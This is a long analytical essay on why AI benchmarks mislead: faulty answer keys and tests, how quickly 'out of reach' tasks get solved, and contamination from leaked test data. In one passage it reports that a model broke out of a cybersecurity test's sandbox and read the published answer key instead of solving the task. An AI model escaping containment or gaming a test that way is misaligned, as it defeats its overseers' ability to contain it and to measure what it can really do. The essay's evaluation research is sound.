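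The repairs raised models' scores by 7 to 10 points on average across the exam, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2's score on those questions rose from 14% to 52%. After the repairs, every model with published scores did at least as well on the revised questions as on the whole exam, which suggests that these questions had seemed so hard mainly because they were faulty. But the evidence is not fully independent, because models helped find the faults and suggest repairs.

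Careful screening does not always prevent these problems. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code to pass tests that the model can't see. Some of these check that the problem is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works. Three engineers had checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company has stopped using it. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description did not, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. For example, one set of tests used a function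 called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gave the function another name would fail.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. That is about 82 tasks, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark was faulty. A model that solved only the sound tasks could score at most 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a detail from the project's release notes that the tests required but the description did not. This was a sign of contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination was OpenAI's other reason for dropping the benchmark.

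OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation. A model that solved every sound task and no broken ones would score about 70%, but the best model had scored 80.3%, so it must have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete work. Others may have had hidden requirements that the model guessed or remembered.

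FrontierMath had even more errors, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted its problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* (2026) announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had contained errors. Scores went up and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to Epoch AI's posts as collected in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Such errors may therefore matter little when comparing models, which all face the same faulty questions, but they matter much more for a claim that a model can't do something, because they make every model look weaker than it is.

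### How an evaluator can check a test

An evaluator can catch impossible tasks by requiring a reference solution that has been run through the same marking process as the model's answers and passed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* recommends checking that puzzles are solvable before testing any model, which would have been easy for River Crossing. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, giving only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements. A computer can search them all in moments and find that no route works.

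A reference solution shows that a task is possible, but not that the tests will accept other correct solutions. Every task in SWE-bench Verified came with a human fix that passed its tests, yet some of those tests rejected other correct fixes. Evaluators can reduce this risk by adding a second solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the tests, and some incomplete solutions that the tests should reject.

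An exam's reference solution may contain the same mistake as its answer key. One question in Humanity's Last Exam concerned a method in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to state how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The reference solution gave a rate below 100% because of small numerical differences between computer operations. Zhai and colleagues corrected this to exactly 100%, since the question was about the method and not the hardware.

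Independent solvers can catch such mistakes if they work without seeing the key. When two experts reach the same answer and it differs from the key, the key is probably wrong. But some problems would take each expert days, and the few people who can solve them may have learned the same mistaken result. If no available expert can solve a problem, that doesn't show whether it is faulty or just very hard.

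Stronger models can do some of this checking for weaker evaluators. OpenAI writes that better models have made faults easier to find, and Epoch AI's AI-assisted review seems to have been broadly right. Evaluators can start with questions where a model confidently disagrees with the answer key, which was common among the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired. But models can share mistakes. If an evaluator changes the key whenever several models agree on another answer, scores will rise whether or not the new key is right. Someone still has to judge the models' arguments, and that person may also be wrong.

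Evaluators can also read the transcripts of failed attempts, which often takes much less skill than solving the task. A reader can see that an answer broke off at the token limit, or that a program failed only because a function had an unexpected name. With a simulator, the reader can find the first wrong move, as Shojaee and colleagues did. But if a model and the answer key disagree on a research problem, and the reader can't follow the proof of either answer, the reader can't tell from the transcript which is right. Evaluators who read only the failures also miss tests that accept bad work. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of its tasks, more than twice the share that the AI agents found.

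Easier versions of a task provide another check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which showed that it could follow the instructions and that the simulator could recognise a correct answer. The check is less useful if larger versions of the task differ in more than size. River Crossing with a three-person boat is solvable for five pairs but impossible for six, so success on small puzzles would not have revealed the fault in the larger ones.

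When nobody can solve a task, the evaluator may have to estimate how likely the answer key is to be wrong from similar questions that people could check. FrontierMath shows how uncertain such an estimate can be. Reviewers found errors in 43% of the problems in its three easier tiers and 38% in the hardest tier, so the error rate did not seem to rise with difficulty. But Epoch AI removed 14% of the hardest problems and less than 2% of the others, which may mean that the hardest ones were harder to fix. The hardest problems are also harder to check, so the reviewers may have missed more of their errors.

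## Have tasks chosen to be out of reach stayed out of reach?

The next model may answer a sound question that every current model fails. People who build a hard test are therefore forecasting, explicitly or not, how long models will keep failing it. Several have stated their forecasts, and later scores show how accurate those forecasts were.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath launched in late 2024 and grew to about 300 unpublished problems, now called Tiers 1 to 3. At first, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems. Fields Medalist Terence Tao thought they would stay beyond AI for at least several years. In *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Yang-Hui He, who later wrote problems for the benchmark, recalls a general feeling that it would stay out of reach for years and that scores would not pass 5%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 reached about 25%. Epoch AI's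 *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March 2026.

Epoch AI also asked leading mathematicians about research in general. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would surpass people at research in about ten years. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. It is too early to judge these forecasts, because research includes choosing questions as well as answering them. But by autumn 2026, AI working alone had solved five open problems in a later part of FrontierMath.

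Epoch AI responded to the rising scores with Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. It invited mathematicians to a weekend in Berkeley in May 2025, and in the invitation, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, it asked for problems "resistant to foreseeable AI". Mathematicians earned $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty of them spent two days looking for problems that they could solve and the model could not, and they found ten. Epoch AI thought that some Tier 4 problems might remain unsolved by AI "for decades", in a description quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper about a system of AI agents for mathematical research.

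| Date | System | Tier 4 score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable | about 90% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The launch-day figure comes from the forecasting site Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. In autumn 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, all models together had solved nine of the 48 private problems. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026, 14 months after the tier's launch, corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems that remained after corrections. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that the model had also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

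Part of the rise in 2026 came from Epoch AI's June repairs, which affected 19 of the 50 Tier 4 problems. If those 19 were impossible to score on as written, the maximum score before June was about 62%, and the 48% reached in May was already more than three-quarters of that.

The repairs also make one failed forecast more understandable. A May 2026 copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* shows a 4% chance that any system would reach 90% by the end of the year. That score would probably have been impossible on the uncorrected test. Under the rules, a corrected version of similar difficulty would count, so forecasters could have allowed for repairs, but few people outside Epoch AI could have known how many problems needed them.

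### Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI

Humanity's Last Exam left out questions that models could answer, so scores were bound to start low, and the best model scored 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but the model could use tools, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Some of the answer keys are also wrong. Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, had written that models might plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. They thought it might be the last broad academic exam with short answers, but that did not mean they expected models to keep failing it.

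The ARC-AGI tests use tasks that people find easy. The first version, from 2019, consists of small visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. It stayed out of reach for about five years, until OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 using a very large amount of computation. The second version came out in March 2025, and a Google model scored 84.6% on it within a year.

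The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the model in unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so it has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve every game. When ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% that September. The model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

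That score depended on the set-up. With ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model keep only the notes it writes, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort. With software that preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 98.6% at the same effort, and the run cost $17,000 instead of $26,000. An evaluator who used only the standard software would have concluded that more than a third of the test was out of reach.

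### A forecast revised within weeks

Forecasts by professionals who follow AI closely have also been too low. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, predicted the length of software task that the best model would complete about half the time by the end of the year. Task length is the time a human expert would need. The best model at the time managed about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra predicted 24 hours because progress might have sped up. She put the middle 60% of outcomes at about 15 to 40 hours.

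In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. On 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that models would pass 100 hours by December. METR's estimate was still below 24 hours, but the forecast had ten months left to run. Results on individual tasks partly persuaded Cotra. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and other AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra also doubted that METR could create new tasks hard enough to measure models through the end of the year.

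### Why the choices failed

Test-makers usually choose tasks that are hard for people, but different tasks are hard for models. Few mathematicians know more than one or two research fields well, whereas a language model's training data broadly covers all of them. Ken Ono, a judge at the Berkeley meeting, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level problem. According to Scientific American, the model spent two minutes on the literature, tried a simpler version of the problem, and produced a correct solution within about ten minutes.

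First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, takes its problems from unpublished research so that a model cannot look up the answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI systems on ten of these problems. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry. The result was new, but most of the method came from a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem.

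Models can also do poorly on tasks that seem easy for people. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes a test that its staff made from a piece of IKEA furniture. They laid out and labelled the parts, then asked models which step of the instructions first used each one. The best models got about 40% right. Based on a few informal trials, the staff thought people could finish in well under half an hour.

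The time a task takes a person is also an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. Cotra points out that a month-long software project usually divides into smaller pieces, while a one-hour repair often doesn't. If a model can do each piece and keep good records, the whole project may be little harder than its parts. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months. Even so, a task that takes a person 20 times as long may be much less than 20 times as hard for a model.

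The rules of a test can also favour models. Each Tier 4 answer had to be a single exact number so that software could mark it. Yang-Hui He notes that developers now train models by rewarding answers that software can check, especially in mathematics. Test-makers who require automatic marking therefore choose the kind of task on which this training works best.

Choosing tasks because one model failed them can also make them look harder for that model than they are. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 draft problems. If the test-maker discards every problem it solves on the first attempt, about 70 remain, and the model will solve about 21 of those on its next attempt. This may partly explain why o4-mini scored 6% on Tier 4, even though mathematicians had been rewarded for problems it failed.

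More attempts would remove the problems that survived screening by luck, but they wouldn't show how far the rest lie beyond the model. In late April 2026, the contributors to First Proof tried their ten problems on several leading models, with a limit of 30 minutes, and the models solved none. About a month later, the four systems in the formal test had up to 24 hours, and expert referees passed at least one solution to each of seven problems. One system was a stronger version of a model used in the screening, and the others were programs that organised the work of publicly available models. Much of what had looked out of reach in April was therefore within reach of a better set-up, without a new generation of models. No system made substantial progress on one problem, in metric geometry, although its screening result had been the same as for the seven that were solved.

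A low first score is a poor predictor of how long a test will last. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, started with GPT-4 at 39%, well above the 25% expected from guessing. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, said on an Epoch podcast that models took about two years to saturate it. Tier 4 started at 6% and lasted little more than half as long.

Burnham also described progress as coming in jumps. Models became able to solve some mathematics tests when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, and many programming tasks when coding agents began to work well. A test-maker who extends a trend from before such a jump will overestimate how long the test will stay out of reach.

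### Can anyone predict which tasks will be hard?

Researchers have had some success predicting failures from what a task requires rather than how impressive it looks. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as a type of reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model uses the rubrics to rate every question. The method compares these ratings with the tested model's past results to build a profile of that model's abilities, then estimates its chance of success on a new question.

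Zhou and colleagues tried this with 15 language models and 63 kinds of task. Their predictions were more accurate than those of statistical methods based directly on the question text, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks. An evaluator could use such a method to find questions a given model will probably fail, and to learn which demand makes them hard. But the profile describes a model the evaluator has already tested. The evaluator can't use it to predict how long a task will stay out of reach, because that depends on how much the next model improves on each demand.

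Experts' ratings of unsolved problems have a mixed record. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate set of problems that no human had solved when contributors proposed them. Proposers and referees graded each problem in advance, from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". By the autumn of 2026, according to figures from Yang-Hui He, AI had solved ten of the 49, half with human help. It had solved eight of the 40 problems in the two lower grades (20%) and two of the nine in the two higher grades (22%). The grades describe importance more than difficulty, and nine problems are very few, but the grades would not have helped an evaluator find problems beyond AI.

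Another benchmark rated its problems by how solvable they seemed, and so far models have reached the easier levels first. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) contains ten problems with known solutions and 103 unsolved ones at three levels. GPT-5.4 Pro solved three unsolved problems, all at the easiest level. The later GPT-5.6 Sol solved the same three and three more at the middle level, but none at the hardest. It solved only seven of the ten problems with known solutions. The levels seem to be a fair guide to the order in which models solve problems, but a model can solve some problems at one level without having solved all the easier ones.

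### Tasks that still resist

The best current models still fail most of the hardest problems that people have picked out in advance. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a test made from questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects these questions, chose the 68 that seemed most difficult and interesting from 652 open in August 2026. To pass, a model must prove or disprove a statement in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and four other models solved none.

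Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, so the result shows only what the models could do under those conditions. It may also understate their mathematical ability, because a model might find a correct argument but run out of money while proving standard results that Lean's library lacks. The two solutions are not trivial, since Bloom required that each problem's solution would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

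A much larger set gives a similar result. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to one of its models. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions, or about 234, which is 6% of the problems posed. Most of the rest settle special cases. The paper estimates, very roughly, that each result took between $100 and $1,000 of computation. Perhaps nine in ten problems went unsolved at that price, but these figures don't show how many would remain unsolved at ten times the price, or how many have no solution of the required kind. Adamczewski and Bloom note that FrontierMath: Open Problems estimates that 10% to 40% of its own problems are unsolvable as posed.

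Outside mathematics, models have trouble with research that has no clear path to success. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which models had to invent a method of training AI that would match a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the human method. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of its gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

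Figures from daily work also show a gap between benchmark results and practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such internal data with estimates based on benchmarks. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmarks implied that OpenAI's models could do tasks 33 times as long as those they managed in practice, and Google's models tasks 41 times as long.

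Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can mark, while real work is messier. FrontierMath's bias towards automatic marking fits this argument. But it doesn't follow that the real tasks are beyond the models. Some requests may have been vague or impossible, an objection Naam also discusses, and staff may stop an agent long before an evaluator would. The success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks had also doubled from 23% in March. A test-maker who took the March figure as a lasting limit would have repeated the mistake of people who expected FrontierMath scores to stay below 5%.

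Asking good questions may be even harder for AI. Yang-Hui He and colleagues proposed the Birch Test, which requires an AI to produce, without human steering, a conjecture that is clear enough to state and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. He thinks no major conjecture by an AI has passed yet. But whether a conjecture is interesting is a matter of judgment, and First Proof's organisers say they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure how well AI asks questions.

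### What harder tests cost

Epoch AI believes people can keep building hard tests if they accept higher costs. In its 2026 newsletter, it says the usual recipe for a reasoning test is obsolete. That recipe called for text-only tasks that were easy to mark, that took experts no more than several hours, and on which human experts beat AI. Epoch AI recommends giving up at least one of these features. Test-makers could use images, as in the furniture test, or set much longer projects. They could have human judges mark work that software can't, as the judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad did for AI systems in 2025. Or they could use problems no human has solved.

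The obvious objection is that such problems are expensive. At $7,500 each, 50 Tier 4 problems would cost $375,000 in rewards alone. For the unsolved problems that followed, Yang-Hui He says Epoch AI brought together about 500 mathematicians and physicists in five cities and accepted about 50 problems. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that such costs will keep rising, and faster as models improve. In their model, a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best AI systems, so a test-maker who wants to keep up must pay for questions at that level. They assume that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with difficulty, because few people can write the hardest ones. They add that test-makers will invest too little, since most of the benefit goes to others.

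Esposito and Zhang assume the steep rise rather than prove it. They support it with data on more than 1,000 professionals from the hiring platform micro1, which show that scarce expert judgment commands a premium. But their model puts questions and AI systems on a single scale of difficulty. The furniture test cost almost nothing, and the best models still failed it more than half the time. *FrontierMath Erdős* required only one expert to choose from a list he already kept, and nobody had to know the answers. Costs seem more likely to rise for tests that need both a human expert who can do the task and an AI that can't.

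Delay before a benchmark's release is a more serious problem than money. Tom Adamczewski, who co-wrote *FrontierMath Erdős*, also worked on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. He told the Epoch AI podcast that models had saturated many of the early tasks before the benchmark was released. They could rebuild a text-conversion program of about 16,000 lines, a task he guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. At the time, models had not completed the largest tasks, of about 100,000 lines, but he thought they probably would with more tokens.

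Burnham's answer is for test-makers to work faster. They can release a small sample of hard tasks first and abandon the project if models solve them. They can also hire more people to write tasks in parallel, though someone still has to review the results. AI can help too. Adamczewski guessed that it doubled his speed, but said he was very unsure. Burnham also suggested that if someone spends half a day trying to get a model to do a useful task and it still fails, that task can be turned into a benchmark.

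This is a good argument for tests that track progress. Burnham thinks even a test that models saturate on the day of release is useful, because it shows how much they can do. A developer who needs to rule out a dangerous capability can't use such a result, because it sets no upper bound on what the models can do. They need a test that models fail for as long as the safety decision relies on it, and that resembles the dangerous task closely enough for the failure to matter. A furniture puzzle may be cheap to build and hard to solve, but failing it is almost no evidence about a model's ability to help with weapons. Some of Epoch AI's remedies also remove things a weaker evaluator relies on, such as a worked solution or software that can mark the answers.

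## Does a hard task stay hard once it has been published?

Many hard tests became easy because models improved, but a test can also become easy for a model that has not improved if the tasks are public. The answers may enter the model's training data, the developer may train the model on close variants of the tasks, or the model may look up the answers during the test.

Test questions often enter training data because developers train models on huge amounts of web text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one collection of web text for questions from well-known tests. It counted 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam, as contaminated, and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a science exam unrelated to ARC-AGI. The number of contaminated ARC-Challenge questions was about 17 times that in an older collection that ends in 2020.

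A question's presence in such a collection doesn't prove that a particular model learned it, but some models can recite test questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) studied four base models, which have so far been trained mainly to continue text. Each model got a few solved examples and one test question, and could keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests that weren't in its input, with the correct answers. It reproduced 96% of the programming tasks in the HumanEval test along with their reference solutions, and copied a misspelling of "example". A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of the tasks.

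A developer can also raise a score without using the test items, for example by training the model on similar tasks or tuning it to the answer format. A model with internet access may find the answers online. In August 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a cybersecurity test's closed environment and read the published answer key instead of solving the task, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026).

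### Which way the errors run

Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so it does not by itself lead an evaluator to wrongly conclude that a task is beyond the model. Suppose a model can solve 20 of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It will answer 25 from memory and solve 15 of the other 75, for a score of 40. The evaluator overestimates the model, but the 60 failures are real, so the score is still an upper limit on what the model can solve in that set-up, though a higher one than a clean test would give.

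In general, if a model can solve a share *s* of the questions and has memorised a random share *c*, its score will be

*s* + *c*(1 − *s*).

As *c* approaches 1, so does the score, and the evaluator can no longer use the test to show that the model is unable to do the work, even if it is. If a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that scored 50%, about 38 leaked answers would be enough to trigger them for the model in the example. Triggering them by mistake is safe but expensive, and the evaluator then needs a new set of hard questions.

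Evaluators can make the opposite mistake when they correct for contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* recalculates each score by marking every recited question wrong, which lowers ERNIE's score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, from 91% to 17%. But the model may well be able to solve many of the problems it has memorised, so 17% is a conservative estimate of what it can do without relying on memory. An evaluator who treated it as an upper bound would wrongly conclude that most school arithmetic was beyond the model.

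Memory can also cause failures directly. Kimi K3.1 sometimes lists rules from a test's hidden marking software as if they were in its instructions. When researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the model kept following the old rule.

### Comparing old questions with new ones

Evaluators can find out how much of a model's score comes from memory by writing new questions that match an old test. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues hired people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones, so the new ones were no harder. Some models still scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K.

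The leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Their developers may have kept the old test out of the training data, or the models may have been able to solve such problems even without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, this method can't detect contamination in a model that can solve the problems without the leaked answers.

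A more recent test, MaxxBench, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 known programming tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k, but they could also have happened because the changes made the tasks harder.

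Changing a question can give misleading results. In a well-known 2024 study, researchers at Apple added a supposedly irrelevant detail to arithmetic problems, and GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) generated 945 problems of this kind and found a similar drop. But when another model checked whether the added details were truly irrelevant, only 117 problems passed. One rejected problem asked for a basketball player's points and mentioned that three of his baskets had later counted for two points instead of three. On the 117 problems that passed, the drop was at most two percentage points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A second checker model accepted about three times as many problems, and the drop disappeared on those too.

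Researchers could compare the difficulty of GSM1k's questions with that of older ones by timing people, because almost anyone can do school arithmetic. A weaker evaluator has no such check for questions that take a specialist days, so it can't easily tell whether a model scores lower on new questions because of contamination in the old ones or because the new ones are harder.

Evaluators can use publication dates to detect contamination without writing new questions. If a model does worse on questions published after its training data ends, it may have memorised some of the earlier ones. Models showed such a drop on LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming-contest problems. In *Test of Time* (2025), Zhang, Dev and colleagues had a language model reword 400 of its problems without changing their solutions. On the reworded problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop.

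They found the same sensitivity to wording in questions based on mathematics and physics papers. When models filled in missing words in the abstracts, they mostly did worse on papers published after their training data ended. But on 1,643 multi-step questions that a language model had written from the papers, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the later papers. This may be because recent papers contain more easy results. If so, the method has a further weakness, because it depends on questions from different dates being equally hard.

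A model can have read the source of a question without any visible effect on the before-and-after comparison, so the absence of a drop does not show that the training data was clean. The team also took 40 papers known to be in the training data of an open model, OLMo 2, and estimated which training documents had most influenced its answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the reworded ones.

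### Searching for leaked answers

When a test allows web access, the evaluator can check which pages the model opened. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used six medical benchmarks to test research agents, which are models that search the web and read pages before they answer. A language model judged whether each page gave away the answer. On the worst affected benchmark, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research opened pages that gave away the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its current answer was right 19% of the time one step before it opened such a page, and 79% of the time one step after. But the effect on whole benchmarks was smaller, with scores inflated by at most 4%.

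Leaked answers don't always raise a model's score much. For 60 of 100 medical exam questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with web access and 97% without it.

The language model that judged the pages found 83% of the leaks that people had identified on one benchmark, with no false alarms. But an evaluator can check only the pages in the agent's records, and commercial systems often don't reveal every search. Searching for the questions independently can also miss pages. *BenchMarker* (2026) combines Google's search service with GPT-5 to look for multiple-choice questions online. When it flagged a question as leaked, it was right 86% of the time, but it missed many leaks, partly because the search service returned only some of the results a person would see.

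Recitation tests can also miss contamination, because a model may have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the question word for word. They can raise false alarms too. WinoGrande, a language test, consists of paired sentences that differ by one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four base models appeared to recite 13% to 14% of it, including the two that recited almost nothing from most other tests. Detection can be harder still in models trained to reason at length. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained advanced reasoning models, as a final step, on test questions with worked reasoning. Scores rose sharply, but most detectors did little better than chance at identifying the contamination.

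Finding a leaked answer or a model that recites a test question is good evidence of contamination, but finding neither is weak evidence that the test is clean. Similarly, it is easier to show that a model can do a task than to show that it cannot.

### What it costs to keep a test clean

The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. The GSM1k team did so at first, and promised to publish the test by June 2025, or earlier if three independently developed open models reached 95%. But to test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the companies that ran them. They believed that companies usually don't train on such data, but they also held back a few finished problems, enough to reveal a leak but too few to replace the test. Every further use of a secret test risks a leak, unless the evaluator can run the model on its own computers.

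Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside teams could audit Humanity's Last Exam because its questions were public. Most FrontierMath problems were secret, and Epoch AI announced about 18 months after the benchmark's launch that a large share of them contained errors. If a developer says that its model failed a secret test, outsiders have to trust the evaluator that the questions were sound and hard enough. The evaluator can let a few independent reviewers see the questions, but each reviewer makes a leak more likely.

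Evaluators can instead renew a test with questions written after the model's training data ends. These questions can be public, but they are fresh only for models trained before they appeared. The evaluator has to keep producing new ones of the same difficulty, or results from different dates will not be comparable. That is manageable in programming, where contests supply new problems anyway, but much harder for research problems that only a few specialists can write. Open research problems have no answer to leak, but each can serve as a test only until someone solves it.

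Language models can produce fresh questions much more cheaply. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested this defence on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models had to fill in a missing part of each question, which is easier for a model that has memorised the question. The paper concludes that its generated questions resist contamination better than earlier tests. It also suggests that the models guessed some missing answer options from patterns in the questions, so a correct guess doesn't prove that a model has seen the question.

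The main weakness of this method is the quality of the problems it generates. In *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, only one in eight generated problems passed the stricter check, even though they were school arithmetic. An evaluator who can't solve the original task may not notice that a variant has become ambiguous or impossible.

### Training for a known kind of task

METR keeps most of its tasks private, which let it check whether the public ones distorted its time-horizon estimates. About 15% of its roughly 230 tasks are public, along with their solutions and a request not to train on them. When METR left these tasks out, most models' 50% time horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

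Almost all of that difference came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved one of these tasks every time, whereas Opus 4.5 had never solved it. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter, since Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation tasks.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it. All five RE-Bench tasks are public, and without private ones to compare them with, METR couldn't distinguish a leak from a real strength in this kind of work. If the strength is real, the 7-hour figure is too low, and an evaluator who used it as a cautious upper bound would underestimate the model.

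Keeping tasks private also doesn't hide what kinds of task a test contains. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had published descriptions of its tasks. In 2025, the time horizons of leading models were between one and four hours. METR's test had only 14 tasks in that range, and many of the tasks of about that length were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning work. A developer could buy or generate training tasks on the same topics, and solving one or two more of the 14 would noticeably raise its model's time horizon.

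The post doesn't accuse developers of doing this to improve their results. They have commercial reasons to train models on programming and machine learning, and the post argues that METR's tasks therefore measure the skills developers are working on hardest. METR staff replied in the comments that the rapid growth in time horizons does not depend on which curve METR fits to the data. But one of them, a co-author of the original paper, agreed that the limited number and range of tasks was one of the main reasons people read too much into the results.

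A model trained on cybersecurity contests may really be good at them, so a high score may be accurate. But the score does not show that the model has improved as much at work its developer did not train it for.

Developers may also avoid training on certain topics, which can make a model look less capable than it could easily become. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of METR's tasks that take one to two hours, but none of those that take two to four. According to the post, this may have been partly because most of the longer tasks were cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic was cautious about training models in skills that attackers could use. There were only six such tasks, so this is little more than a guess. If it is right, the evaluator would have had to fine-tune the model on similar contests before concluding that the tasks were beyond it.

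## Can a test measure ability above its hardest question?

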